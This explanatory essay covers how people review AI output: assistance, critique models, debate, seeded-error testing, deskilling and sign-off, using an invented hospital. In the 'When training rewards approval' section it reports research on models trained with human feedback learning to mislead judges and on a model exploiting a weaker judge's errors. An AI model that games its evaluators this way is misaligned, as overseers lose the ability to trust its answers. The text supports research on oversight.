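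After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims supporting it. A hospital reviewer could make the same mistake by feeling surer about a patient's ramipril dose after confirming only that the patient takes ramipril.

### Critiques and evidence

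A reviewer may not know what to ask, so researchers have also trained models to point out faults unprompted. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that people identified about 50% more flaws in a summary when shown a model's criticisms of it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, describes CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in AI-written code. For naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, but they caught only about as many bugs.

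Reviewers may find evidence from an AI more useful than its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and judged whether a statement was accurate. They showed different parts of its output to different groups and focused on the 280 statements it was least confident about.

| What people saw | Effect when the assistant's verdict was right | Effect when it was wrong |
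|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | Accuracy rose from 71% to 79% | No significant change (62% without help, 64% with it) |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | Accuracy rose from 71% to 86% | Accuracy fell significantly |

Overall, people scored 73% with search results and quotations, compared with 69% without help. No other form of help made a significant difference. Jain and colleagues then combined people and AI by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and sending the rest to people who saw the evidence. This was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 statements, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the confidence threshold using the same statements, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

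The benefit did not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, those working without help had improved from 75% to 83% accuracy on the full set. Showing people evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A hospital that tests an assistant on newly hired reviewers could therefore overestimate how much it will help them a year later.

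AI has also helped reviewers with more specialised work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing cases in which a court may rule against a defendant who has not responded. The assistant cited the case documents, and reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. Like the invented hospital's reviewers, these reviewers had a definite list of requirements and could check each one against a written record.

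*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports on people who had to choose the right legal provision when reporting illegal online content. Some received "evaluative" help, which sets out evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, people with evaluative help chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than people who saw a conventional explanation. Both groups had the most trouble when the AI's suggestion was wrong but close to correct. In medicine, a dose that is slightly too high may likewise be harder to catch than one that is far too high.

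### Debate between models

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. If so, the judge could reach a right answer that they couldn't have found alone.

The early results depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters quote from a story that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions about the story correctly, compared with 60% without a debate, and AI judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters had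 a text that the judge lacked, but otherwise it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

Many experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assigned, often the wrong one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser. People with mainstream views were right 65.5% of the time when the adviser agreed with them and 52.6% when it did not, which shows how easily a single adviser can mislead people. But doing better than consultancy is a fairly low standard, because the adviser has to defend wrong answers half the time and an ordinary assistant is right much more often.

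In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that talked to a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

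The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% may be no better than chance. The percentages imply that 53 of the 92 people who read a debate ended up with the right answer, which gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%. These judges had also started below 50%, partly because the researchers chose participants so that about half held a mistaken belief about the subject. Some improvement would therefore be likely even if everyone had guessed again.

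Carro and colleagues got better results when they combined people's judgements in groups and gave more weight to confident votes. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question after reading the debate added nothing. Reading the debates had unpredictable effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

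### Where the human experiments stand

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements by 416 people on tasks such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one form of help, participants saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order. In the other, Gemini split a question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table compares the results with those of the other recent human experiments that report accuracy before and after help or with and without it.

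| Experiment | Help | People without it | AI alone | People with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Conversation with a model | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | AI answer, then web research | 73% (web research only) | 75% | 74% |
| Jain and colleagues, least confident cases | Search results and quotations | 69% | 61% | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41% | Not measured | 58% |
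| Shi and colleagues | Three possible answers | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | Smaller questions | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods. People often do better with help than alone, but they much less often do clearly better than the AI. The clearest example of people with help outperforming the AI is in Jain and colleagues' least confident cases, where people were already better than the AI without help.

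The main weakness of all these experiments is that the researchers needed to know the answers to calculate the scores, even if they could hide them from participants. If no expert can check a piece of work, nobody can tell whether a reviewer was right to approve it after a debate. A method that works on questions experts can answer may stop working on harder ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four games that simulate oversight. Debate was the most successful method for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

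Organisations can check for this decline by repeating a test with stronger models and harder questions. They can also test an assistant on questions that experts expect to settle later. Until then, if an assisted reviewer approves an answer they could not verify, organisations should still treat it as unverified.

### When training rewards approval

Developers often train a model on people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the judges can't tell which answers are right, the model may learn to produce answers that merely look right.

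In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results in three to ten minutes each. Training increased the share of answers that people approved but not the share that were correct. People accepted wrong answers more often after training, by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

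The training used automatic substitutes for human judgement, such as a model of people's preferences, and the judges had little time, so the result does not show that every model trained on human feedback becomes misleading. But reviewers in a busy hospital also have little time. If the supplier retrained the discharge assistant on the drafts these reviewers approved, approvals could rise while the number of wrong doses stayed the same.

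No one seems to have published a replication with human judges. The closest later experiment is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which a weaker AI model judged a stronger model's mathematical answers. With ordinary training, the stronger model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. When a critic argued against its answers during training, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But critics can also learn to exploit the judge, so developers have to restrain both sides. The experiment used answers that were easy to verify, and it doesn't show that people would be as hard to mislead as the AI judge.

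### AI as the first reviewer

An AI system can also review work before a person sees it. This already happens with most code changes at the company He and colleagues studied. Yu and colleagues tried it with engineers' assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, put the rules into prompts, and asked four language models to review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing.

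DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but also invented some and wrote comments too general to help a developer. The quantitative scores measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. A hospital choosing a first reviewer would also need to know what share of the flaws it detects, because a well-written review can overlook the most dangerous one. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

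The detection rate matters most if people read only what the AI flags. Suppose the invented hospital adds a second AI system that checks all 400 summaries, catches 80% of the serious errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound drafts. It would flag about 46 summaries a day, which the two reviewers could check in 4.6 hours, but it would miss 1.6 of the eight serious errors.

As with the risk score, the reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged summaries. In their other 7.4 hours, they could read 74 of the 354. They would catch only 0.1 to 0.2 more errors a day on average, but the hospital would gradually learn what the AI misses.

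### Shared blind spots

If a person and an AI system both check the same summary, an error gets through only when both miss it. The chance of this is

AI's miss rate × share of the AI's misses that the person also misses

The invented hospital's reviewers miss 30% of serious errors and the second AI system misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 6% of serious errors get past both (0.2 × 0.3). But some errors are hard for both to catch, such as overlooking an allergy recorded only in an old note. If the reviewers miss 60% of the errors that the second system misses, 12% of serious errors get past both (0.2 × 0.6), twice as many.

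With seven reviewers reading every summary, 2.4 serious errors a day would still reach family doctors. Adding the AI check would reduce this to about 0.5 if misses were independent and to about 1.0 if they overlapped in this way. These figures assume that the hospital acts on every correct objection, whoever raises it.

If a person reads only the summaries that the AI flags, the hospital catches an error only when the AI flags the summary containing it and the person then notices the error.

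| Arrangement | Errors missed if misses are independent | Errors missed if the person misses 60% of the AI's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both check every summary, and either can object | 6% | 12% |
| The person checks only what the AI flags | 44% | 38% |

Overlap improves the second row because the errors the person misses are concentrated among those the AI would not have sent her. So a hospital that uses AI as a filter could be pleased by how often its reviewers confirm the flags, even though they would be poor at catching the errors the AI doesn't flag.

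Shi and colleagues' data suggest that 60% is a realistic overlap for hard questions. Without help, the majority view of three people was wrong on 37.5% of all questions, but on 63% of those that Sonnet got wrong. When people had Sonnet's three suggested answers, the majority view was wrong on 79% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. If the hospital's overlap were 79%, the person and the AI would both miss about 16% of serious errors.

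With the help, people's judgements were more like Sonnet's, so they did better on the questions it got right but corrected fewer of its errors. Total accuracy hardly changed as a result. Even when one of the three suggestions was right, people often chose a wrong one. However, Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused the difference, and they deliberately chose tasks on which models did poorly.

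Another AI model may be a less independent check than another person. Sonnet's errors correlated more strongly with Gemini's (about 0.60) than either model's did with those of people working alone (about 0.41). Several copies of one model are likely to be even less independent. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, and panels of seven copies were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

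### Whether AI companies use these methods

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. They gave no source, and companies do not have to publish how they supervise their models, so the claim is hard to verify.

Whether the claim holds also depends on what counts as such a protocol. In 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into the work of the people who rate its models' answers, but the announcement described a plan and gave no results from it. Jain and colleagues also include Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, and Anthropic has said it uses this method to train Claude. The claim is therefore too broad if it covers all supervision by AI, but it is more plausible for debate and other methods that help people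 judge work beyond their own ability.

Reviewers also use AI informally. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of Astra, the company's leading model, to read another copy's output.

### Choosing and testing an assistant

The hypothetical hospital should choose an assistant that lists specific objections and links each one to the patient's record, rather than one that labels drafts as safe, because a reviewer who sees that label may stop checking. It should also prefer tools that fail in different ways from the system that wrote the draft, which is another reason to use simple matching rules where they work.

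The reviewer should finish her usual check and record what she found before she sees the assistant's objections. She would still see the draft from the start, so this would not add the two minutes that listing the essential facts in advance might take. The assistant would then show only the objections she had not raised. She might still dismiss a correct one, but the assistant's objections could not discourage her from raising her own. Shi and colleagues suggest testing a similar arrangement, and the hospital should treat it as only a promising idea until it measures the results.

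The test should separate errors the assistant flags from errors it misses. The figures below are invented but consistent with the 60% overlap described above.

| Serious errors | Reviewer alone catches | Reviewer who sees the assistant's verdict first catches |
|---|---|---|
| The 80% that the assistant flags | 77.5% | 95% |
| The 20% that the assistant misses | 40% | 20% |
| All | 70% | 80% |

With the assistant, the overall detection rate rises by ten points, but the reviewer catches half as many of the errors the assistant misses as she did without it. A manager who looked only at the last row would not see this drop and would buy the assistant. If the reviewer finished her own check first and then accepted every correct objection from the assistant, the two together could catch 88% of the errors.

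The assistant misses only 1.6 errors a day, so the hospital would have to plant some to get enough cases. *EduPanel* (2026) used this method. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%), so noticing a problem did not always lead them to act on it. The hospital should therefore measure both whether the reviewer noticed the error and whether the final summary is correct.

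The hospital should repeat the test after every update to the assistant, and again once reviewers have had several months of practice. Throughout, some reviewers should check some summaries without help, so that the hospital can tell whether the assistant still improves the reviewers' work.

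## Testing whether the review works, and signing it off

The invented hospital has so far only assumed that its reviewers catch 70% of serious errors. It cannot check this by counting the errors they report, because they don't report the ones they miss. A second specialist could reread the approved summaries, but if the 70% is right, she would spend about 16 hours reading 160 summaries for each missed error.

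### Planting known errors

A test that takes fewer resources is to place known faults, called seeded errors, in the review queue and see whether reviewers catch them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends this where natural errors are too rare to provide enough test cases.

In the invented hospital, a pharmacist who is not one of the reviewers takes 40 drafts that she has checked against the record and puts one serious error into each, such as a doubled dose or a deleted allergy. Software mixes these drafts into the queue over 12 and a half days. In that time, the assistant drafts 5,000 summaries and the reviewers read 1,500 of them, drawn at random. The software must hold back every altered draft and send out the correct version, so that a seeded error the reviewers miss never reaches a family doctor. The 40 extra checks add four hours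 to the usual 150 hours of review.

The reviewers should know that the hospital plants errors, but not where. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call planted errors "canaries" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and suggest that a missed one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data in performance reviews. That would be unfair, because a small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's accuracy. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

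### Estimating how many errors got through

Suppose the two reviewers together catch 28 of the 40 seeded errors. Their estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. In the same period, they find 21 serious errors in the 1,500 real summaries. The hospital can then estimate how many errors those summaries contained:

errors present ≈ errors found ÷ detection rate = 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30

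The reviewers therefore missed nine errors. The 1,500 summaries were a random sample, so the hospital can apply the same error rate to the 3,500 that nobody read.

| Summaries | Number | Serious errors (estimated) | Corrected | Reached family doctors (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,500 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Not reviewed | 3,500 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| All | 5,000 | 100 | 21 | 79 |

The hospital could truthfully report that its reviewers caught 70% of the serious errors in the summaries they read, even though 79% of all serious errors reached family doctors. Perfect reviewers would still have missed the 70 errors in the unread summaries, so reading more summaries would help much more than training the existing reviewers.

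These estimates are rough. About 64 errors would have reached family doctors if the true detection rate were 82%, and about 106 if it were 55%. The count of 21 also depends on chance. Allowing for both, the 5,000 summaries could plausibly have contained from 60 to 160 serious errors. Planting 160 errors instead of 40 would narrow the interval for a 70% detection rate to about 62% to 77%, but would take 16 hours of review.

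The hospital also has to measure false alarms because, as Gan and Gan point out, a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to have perfect detection. If the reviewers send back 74 real summaries in which the pharmacist finds nothing wrong, the false-alarm rate is about 5%. At ten minutes each, resolving these cases takes about 12 hours, as much time as the two reviewers together have in a day.

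Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, combines the two rates into one measure of how well a person can tell faulty work from sound work:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. The hospital's reviewers score 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. A reviewer who caught 90% of errors but rejected 30% of sound summaries would score 1.8. She would catch more errors because she rejects more summaries overall, but she would be worse at telling flawed summaries from sound ones. A hospital might still prefer her for the most dangerous medicines, where a missed error is far worse than a false alarm.

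### When planted errors are easier than real ones

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch seeded and real errors at the same rate. But a pharmacist in a hurry may plant obvious mistakes, such as a dose ten times too high. If the reviewers catch only half of the real errors, then the 21 they found came from 42 in the reviewed summaries, which suggests 140 in all 5,000. That would mean 119 errors reached family doctors instead of 79, even though the reviewers' score on the seeded errors would still be 28 out of 40.

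The detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted wrong doses but only 10 of 20 planted omissions. Their average is 70%, but that applies only if half of the real errors are omissions. If three-quarters are omissions, the detection rate falls to 60%, and the 21 errors found imply that 35 were present. The hospital should therefore report a rate for each type of error as well as the average.

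Seeded errors are best based on real errors that reviewers missed and someone else found later, such as an overlooked allergy that was recorded only in an old note. Errors that reviewers caught are less suitable because they may have been easy to spot. Gan and Gan note that even a realistic set measures detection only for the kinds of error it contains.

Planting errors may also change how reviewers work. In the invented hospital, the planted errors raise the share of summaries with a serious error from 2% to about 4.5%, and people who find errors more often may search harder. The hospital could reduce this effect by spreading the 40 errors over several months, but the measured 70% may still be too high.

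### Why the override rate proves little

Managers may prefer to watch the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, because software can record it without anyone planting errors. But the same rate can result from poor or thorough review. In the invented hospital, reviewers correct serious errors in 1.4% of the summaries they read. That figure could mean that 14% of the summaries contain a serious error and reviewers catch one in ten, or that 1.4% do and reviewers catch every one.

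A high override rate is no better proof that human review works than a low one. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes official guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Reviewers can pass that test by disagreeing at random. Green also cites several experiments in which people's overrides tended to make decisions worse.

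Changes in reviewers' behaviour can still suggest where to look. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether review time falls while approvals stay the same, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These measures are easy to game, since a reviewer can leave a patient's record open without reading it. If the override rate falls after an update, the assistant may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. A new round of seeded errors is the best way to find out which.

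### Whether working with AI erodes skill

A test result can also go out of date, because reviewers may lose skills they no longer practise. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared procedures the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

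The study was observational. Nobody assigned doctors or patients to the two periods at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the fall. The doctors may also have tried less hard when the AI was off, without having lost any skill.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. It measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI.

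The doctors in the Polish study were still using AI in other procedures, whereas those in the Norwegian study had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a real decline, because its interval for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. A hospital that uses AI every day and occasionally has to work without it is closer to the Polish situation.

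AI may also prevent people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. On a later test, those with the assistant scored about 50% and the others about 65%, according to The Decoder, and the assistant did not save a significant amount of time. InfoQ (2026) reports that people who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

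The last comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more capable ones may have asked better questions. The experiment also tested learning over a short period and didn't measure whether experts lose skills they already have. Still, the test covered reading and debugging code, which reviewers of AI-written code need to do. A company that hires juniors today and expects them to review AI's work in five years has reason to worry.

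Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents makes these problems worse. The person using an agent also has to oversee it, approving one request after another while a long record of plans and tool calls scrolls by. People tire, start approving by habit and practise the underlying work less, so that, as Mitchell and colleagues put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". Training the agent on those approvals could then lead it to produce plans that people scrutinise even less.

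Much of this is plausible argument rather than measured effect. The source is a position paper, some of its evidence is self-reported, and it presents the training loop only as a possibility. One objection the paper discusses is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Its response is that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent follows a plan with many steps and takes actions that a person has to authorise. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

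### How a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to explain why even a careful organisation might let its reviewers' skills decline. In the model, people and an automated checker look for the same errors, and their evidence adds up:

d′² = untrained ability + trained skill + checker's evidence

In one case, these values are 0.25, 2.46 and 6.25. They add up to 8.96, so d′ is about 3.0 and the organisation detects 91% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the checker fails, the other two values add up to only 2.71, d′ falls to about 1.6 and detection drops to 50%.

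Extra evidence usually helps less when there is already plenty of it, so the same human skill prevents fewer errors on an ordinary day when the checker is better. An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the expected harm from errors will then pay for less practice. The table shows the results for three checkers. All the figures are simulated and depend on values Gan and Gan chose, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of any workplace.

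| Checker in the model | Routine work kept for human practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation in this simulation bears all the harm from missed errors and foresees the loss of skill, so its choice is neither careless nor selfish. Over a long period that includes failures, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15% with the worst. During the failures, it misses 41% with the best and 23% with the worst. A hospital that cares mainly about its average would buy the best checker and accept the risk. One that must keep patients safe during failures would also have to set a minimum level of human skill and pay to maintain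 it.

Retraining people after the checker fails may be too slow. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill in each period, and new training has no effect until four periods after the failure begins. When the checker fails, they need about 37% more skill than the minimum (1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37) to stay at the required level until the training takes effect. An organisation can also get through a failure by delaying decisions or accepting more false alarms. In the simulation with the best checker, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

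The model is limited because a better tool can make experts more valuable in jobs where they interpret what it finds, and because training can replace the practice that automation removes. Gan and Gan propose testing their prediction by introducing a checker to teams in random order and then measuring how well each team detects errors without it.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

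Some industries already require people to keep practising. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

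Evidence from aviation supports the emphasis on recent practice. In a study of 126 airline pilots cited by Gan and Gan, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. But a regulator can encourage practice without knowing how much of it happens. The US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government inspectors found that the agency was not well equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

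The hypothetical hospital could require each reviewer to write five summaries a week from the record, without seeing a draft. If each summary takes 20 minutes, she would spend 100 minutes a week on them and do about 17 fewer of the 300 checks she could do in a five-day week. Every quarter, the hospital could repeat the seeded test with any AI checker switched off. A reviewer returning from a long absence could work beside a colleague until she passes the test. Five summaries a week may be too few or too many, so the hospital should adjust the number based on the test results.

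### Asking people to explain what they approved

Seeded errors work well for discharge summaries, which are short and can be checked against a record. They are harder to use when AI agents have spent weeks changing a large system and nobody is sure what a realistic error would look like. For AI laboratories, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work to check whether they understand it.

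The auditors choose a substantial contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the laboratory trains a model. They study it, then call in the people who directed the work and accepted its results, at short notice so that nobody can cram. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. Participants may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. At least one participant has to give an adequate answer on each important aspect of the work, but no one has to answer everything.

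The proposal sets three levels of understanding:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

The lowest level addresses the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models. In the invented hospital, the standard would require an engineer to explain why the search tool now returns charts on every search, but not what happens inside the language model when it reads a chart.

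The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the team stops developing the contribution, and the laboratory may not release any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. The restriction stays in place during an appeal. After repeated fails, the laboratory suspends the unit's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases. If the meeting does not take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does.

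Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data from 2,135 public code repositories at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. However, people still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use. The review rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave every contributor equal weight.

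These figures don't measure understanding, and comments per line can fall simply because changes have become longer. Public projects may also differ from the laboratories' private work.

Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may hesitate to fail it, so Bodkin and colleagues prefer mandatory audits by outsiders whom the laboratory does not choose. Staff could also be blamed for a workload that managers imposed. The proposal therefore forbids disciplinary action over a failed audit and holds the organisation responsible for fixing the problem. That protection may be hard to enforce when a team's failure delays a valuable product.

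Nobody has yet tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's. They concede that if the pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. One way to find out would be to seed the pilot, without telling the auditors, with a few volunteers who had only read an AI-written summary of the work. If those volunteers passed, the questions would be too easy.

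### When required oversight protects a bad system

Green raises a more basic objection to human review. He examined 41 policies that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they have two flaws. Most research suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. The policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch the mistakes.

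One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin court case about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The state's supreme court was concerned about errors and bias in such tools, but allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court's concerns remain.

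Oversight can also shift blame from leaders and suppliers to frontline staff. After an incorrect face-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed the investigators' sloppy work. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers were more responsible, because they had chosen to use a system that the chief said was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks even effective oversight would let leaders and suppliers avoid answering for their decisions.

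He wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the proposed oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. He does not propose removing people and leaving decisions to the algorithm.

This suggests a reply to the first flaw Green identifies. An organisation can check whether its review works by measuring how many errors reviewers catch and how many false alarms they raise. It can then publish the results and stop the system if they are poor. The evidence is also more mixed than he suggests, since people have sometimes caught more errors when they had source evidence to check. But a good result for one review doesn't show that another works, so each organisation has to test its own.

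The reply is weaker against the second flaw. Seeded errors can't show whether a court should use risk scores in sentencing. The invented hospital could also hide behind a published detection rate of 70% as easily as behind a signature if it left out the 79 errors that got through.

The hospital still has to measure how often its doctors make serious errors when they write summaries themselves. The 79 errors that reached family doctors amount to about 1.6% of the 5,000 summaries. If the hospital doctors' own rate is lower, the assistant has made patients less safe, even if its reviewers are diligent.

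### A sign-off for the invented hospital

A useful sign-off states how much the reviewers checked and who accepts the remaining risk. Reviewers should sign only for the work they did, and a senior manager should sign for the decision to send out summaries that nobody read.

The hospital should decide in advance what would trigger a halt, before anyone is under pressure to keep the system running. For example, it could stop using the assistant if reviewers catch fewer than 22 of 40 seeded errors in a later test. If reviewers still catch 70% of errors on average, the test would trigger a halt only about 1.5% of the time. If their true rate had fallen to 50%, it would trigger one about 68% of the time, so passing one test does not prove that their rate has held steady.

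The following sign-off is invented, like the hospital. The approval lasts only a short time because the hospital has not yet measured its doctors' own error rate.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | The discharge assistant, with the model, prompt, search tool and drug guide that were in use during the test |
| Decision | The hospital may use the assistant to draft summaries for one month |
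| What we checked | The doses, allergies, diagnoses and unfinished tests in 1,500 of 5,000 summaries, drawn at random and compared with the patients' records |
| Who checked | Two clinical reviewers, who spent six minutes on each summary. A pharmacist from outside the team planted the errors and examined the rejected drafts |
| Detection rate | The reviewers caught 28 of 40 seeded errors (70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%). They may catch fewer real errors |
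| False alarms | The reviewers wrongly rejected about 5% of sound summaries |
| Errors that got through | We estimate that the 5,000 summaries contained 100 serious errors, and that 79 of these reached family doctors |
| What we did not check | Nobody read the other 3,500 summaries. The reviewers did not assess security, privacy or fairness, which need separate sign-offs from specialists. We do not know whether doctors would have made fewer errors |
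| Halt at once | A draft contributes to serious harm, reviewers lose access to patients' records, or the supplier changes any part of the system without a new review |
| Halt until we have found and fixed the cause | Reviewers catch fewer than 22 of 40 seeded errors, or find more than 32 serious errors in 1,500 randomly drawn summaries |
| End of approval | The approval lapses after one month. We will not renew it if doctors working without the assistant make serious errors in fewer than 1.6% of summaries |
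| Signatures | Each reviewer signs for the summaries she checked. The medical director signs for the decision to use the assistant and to send out 3,500 summaries unread |
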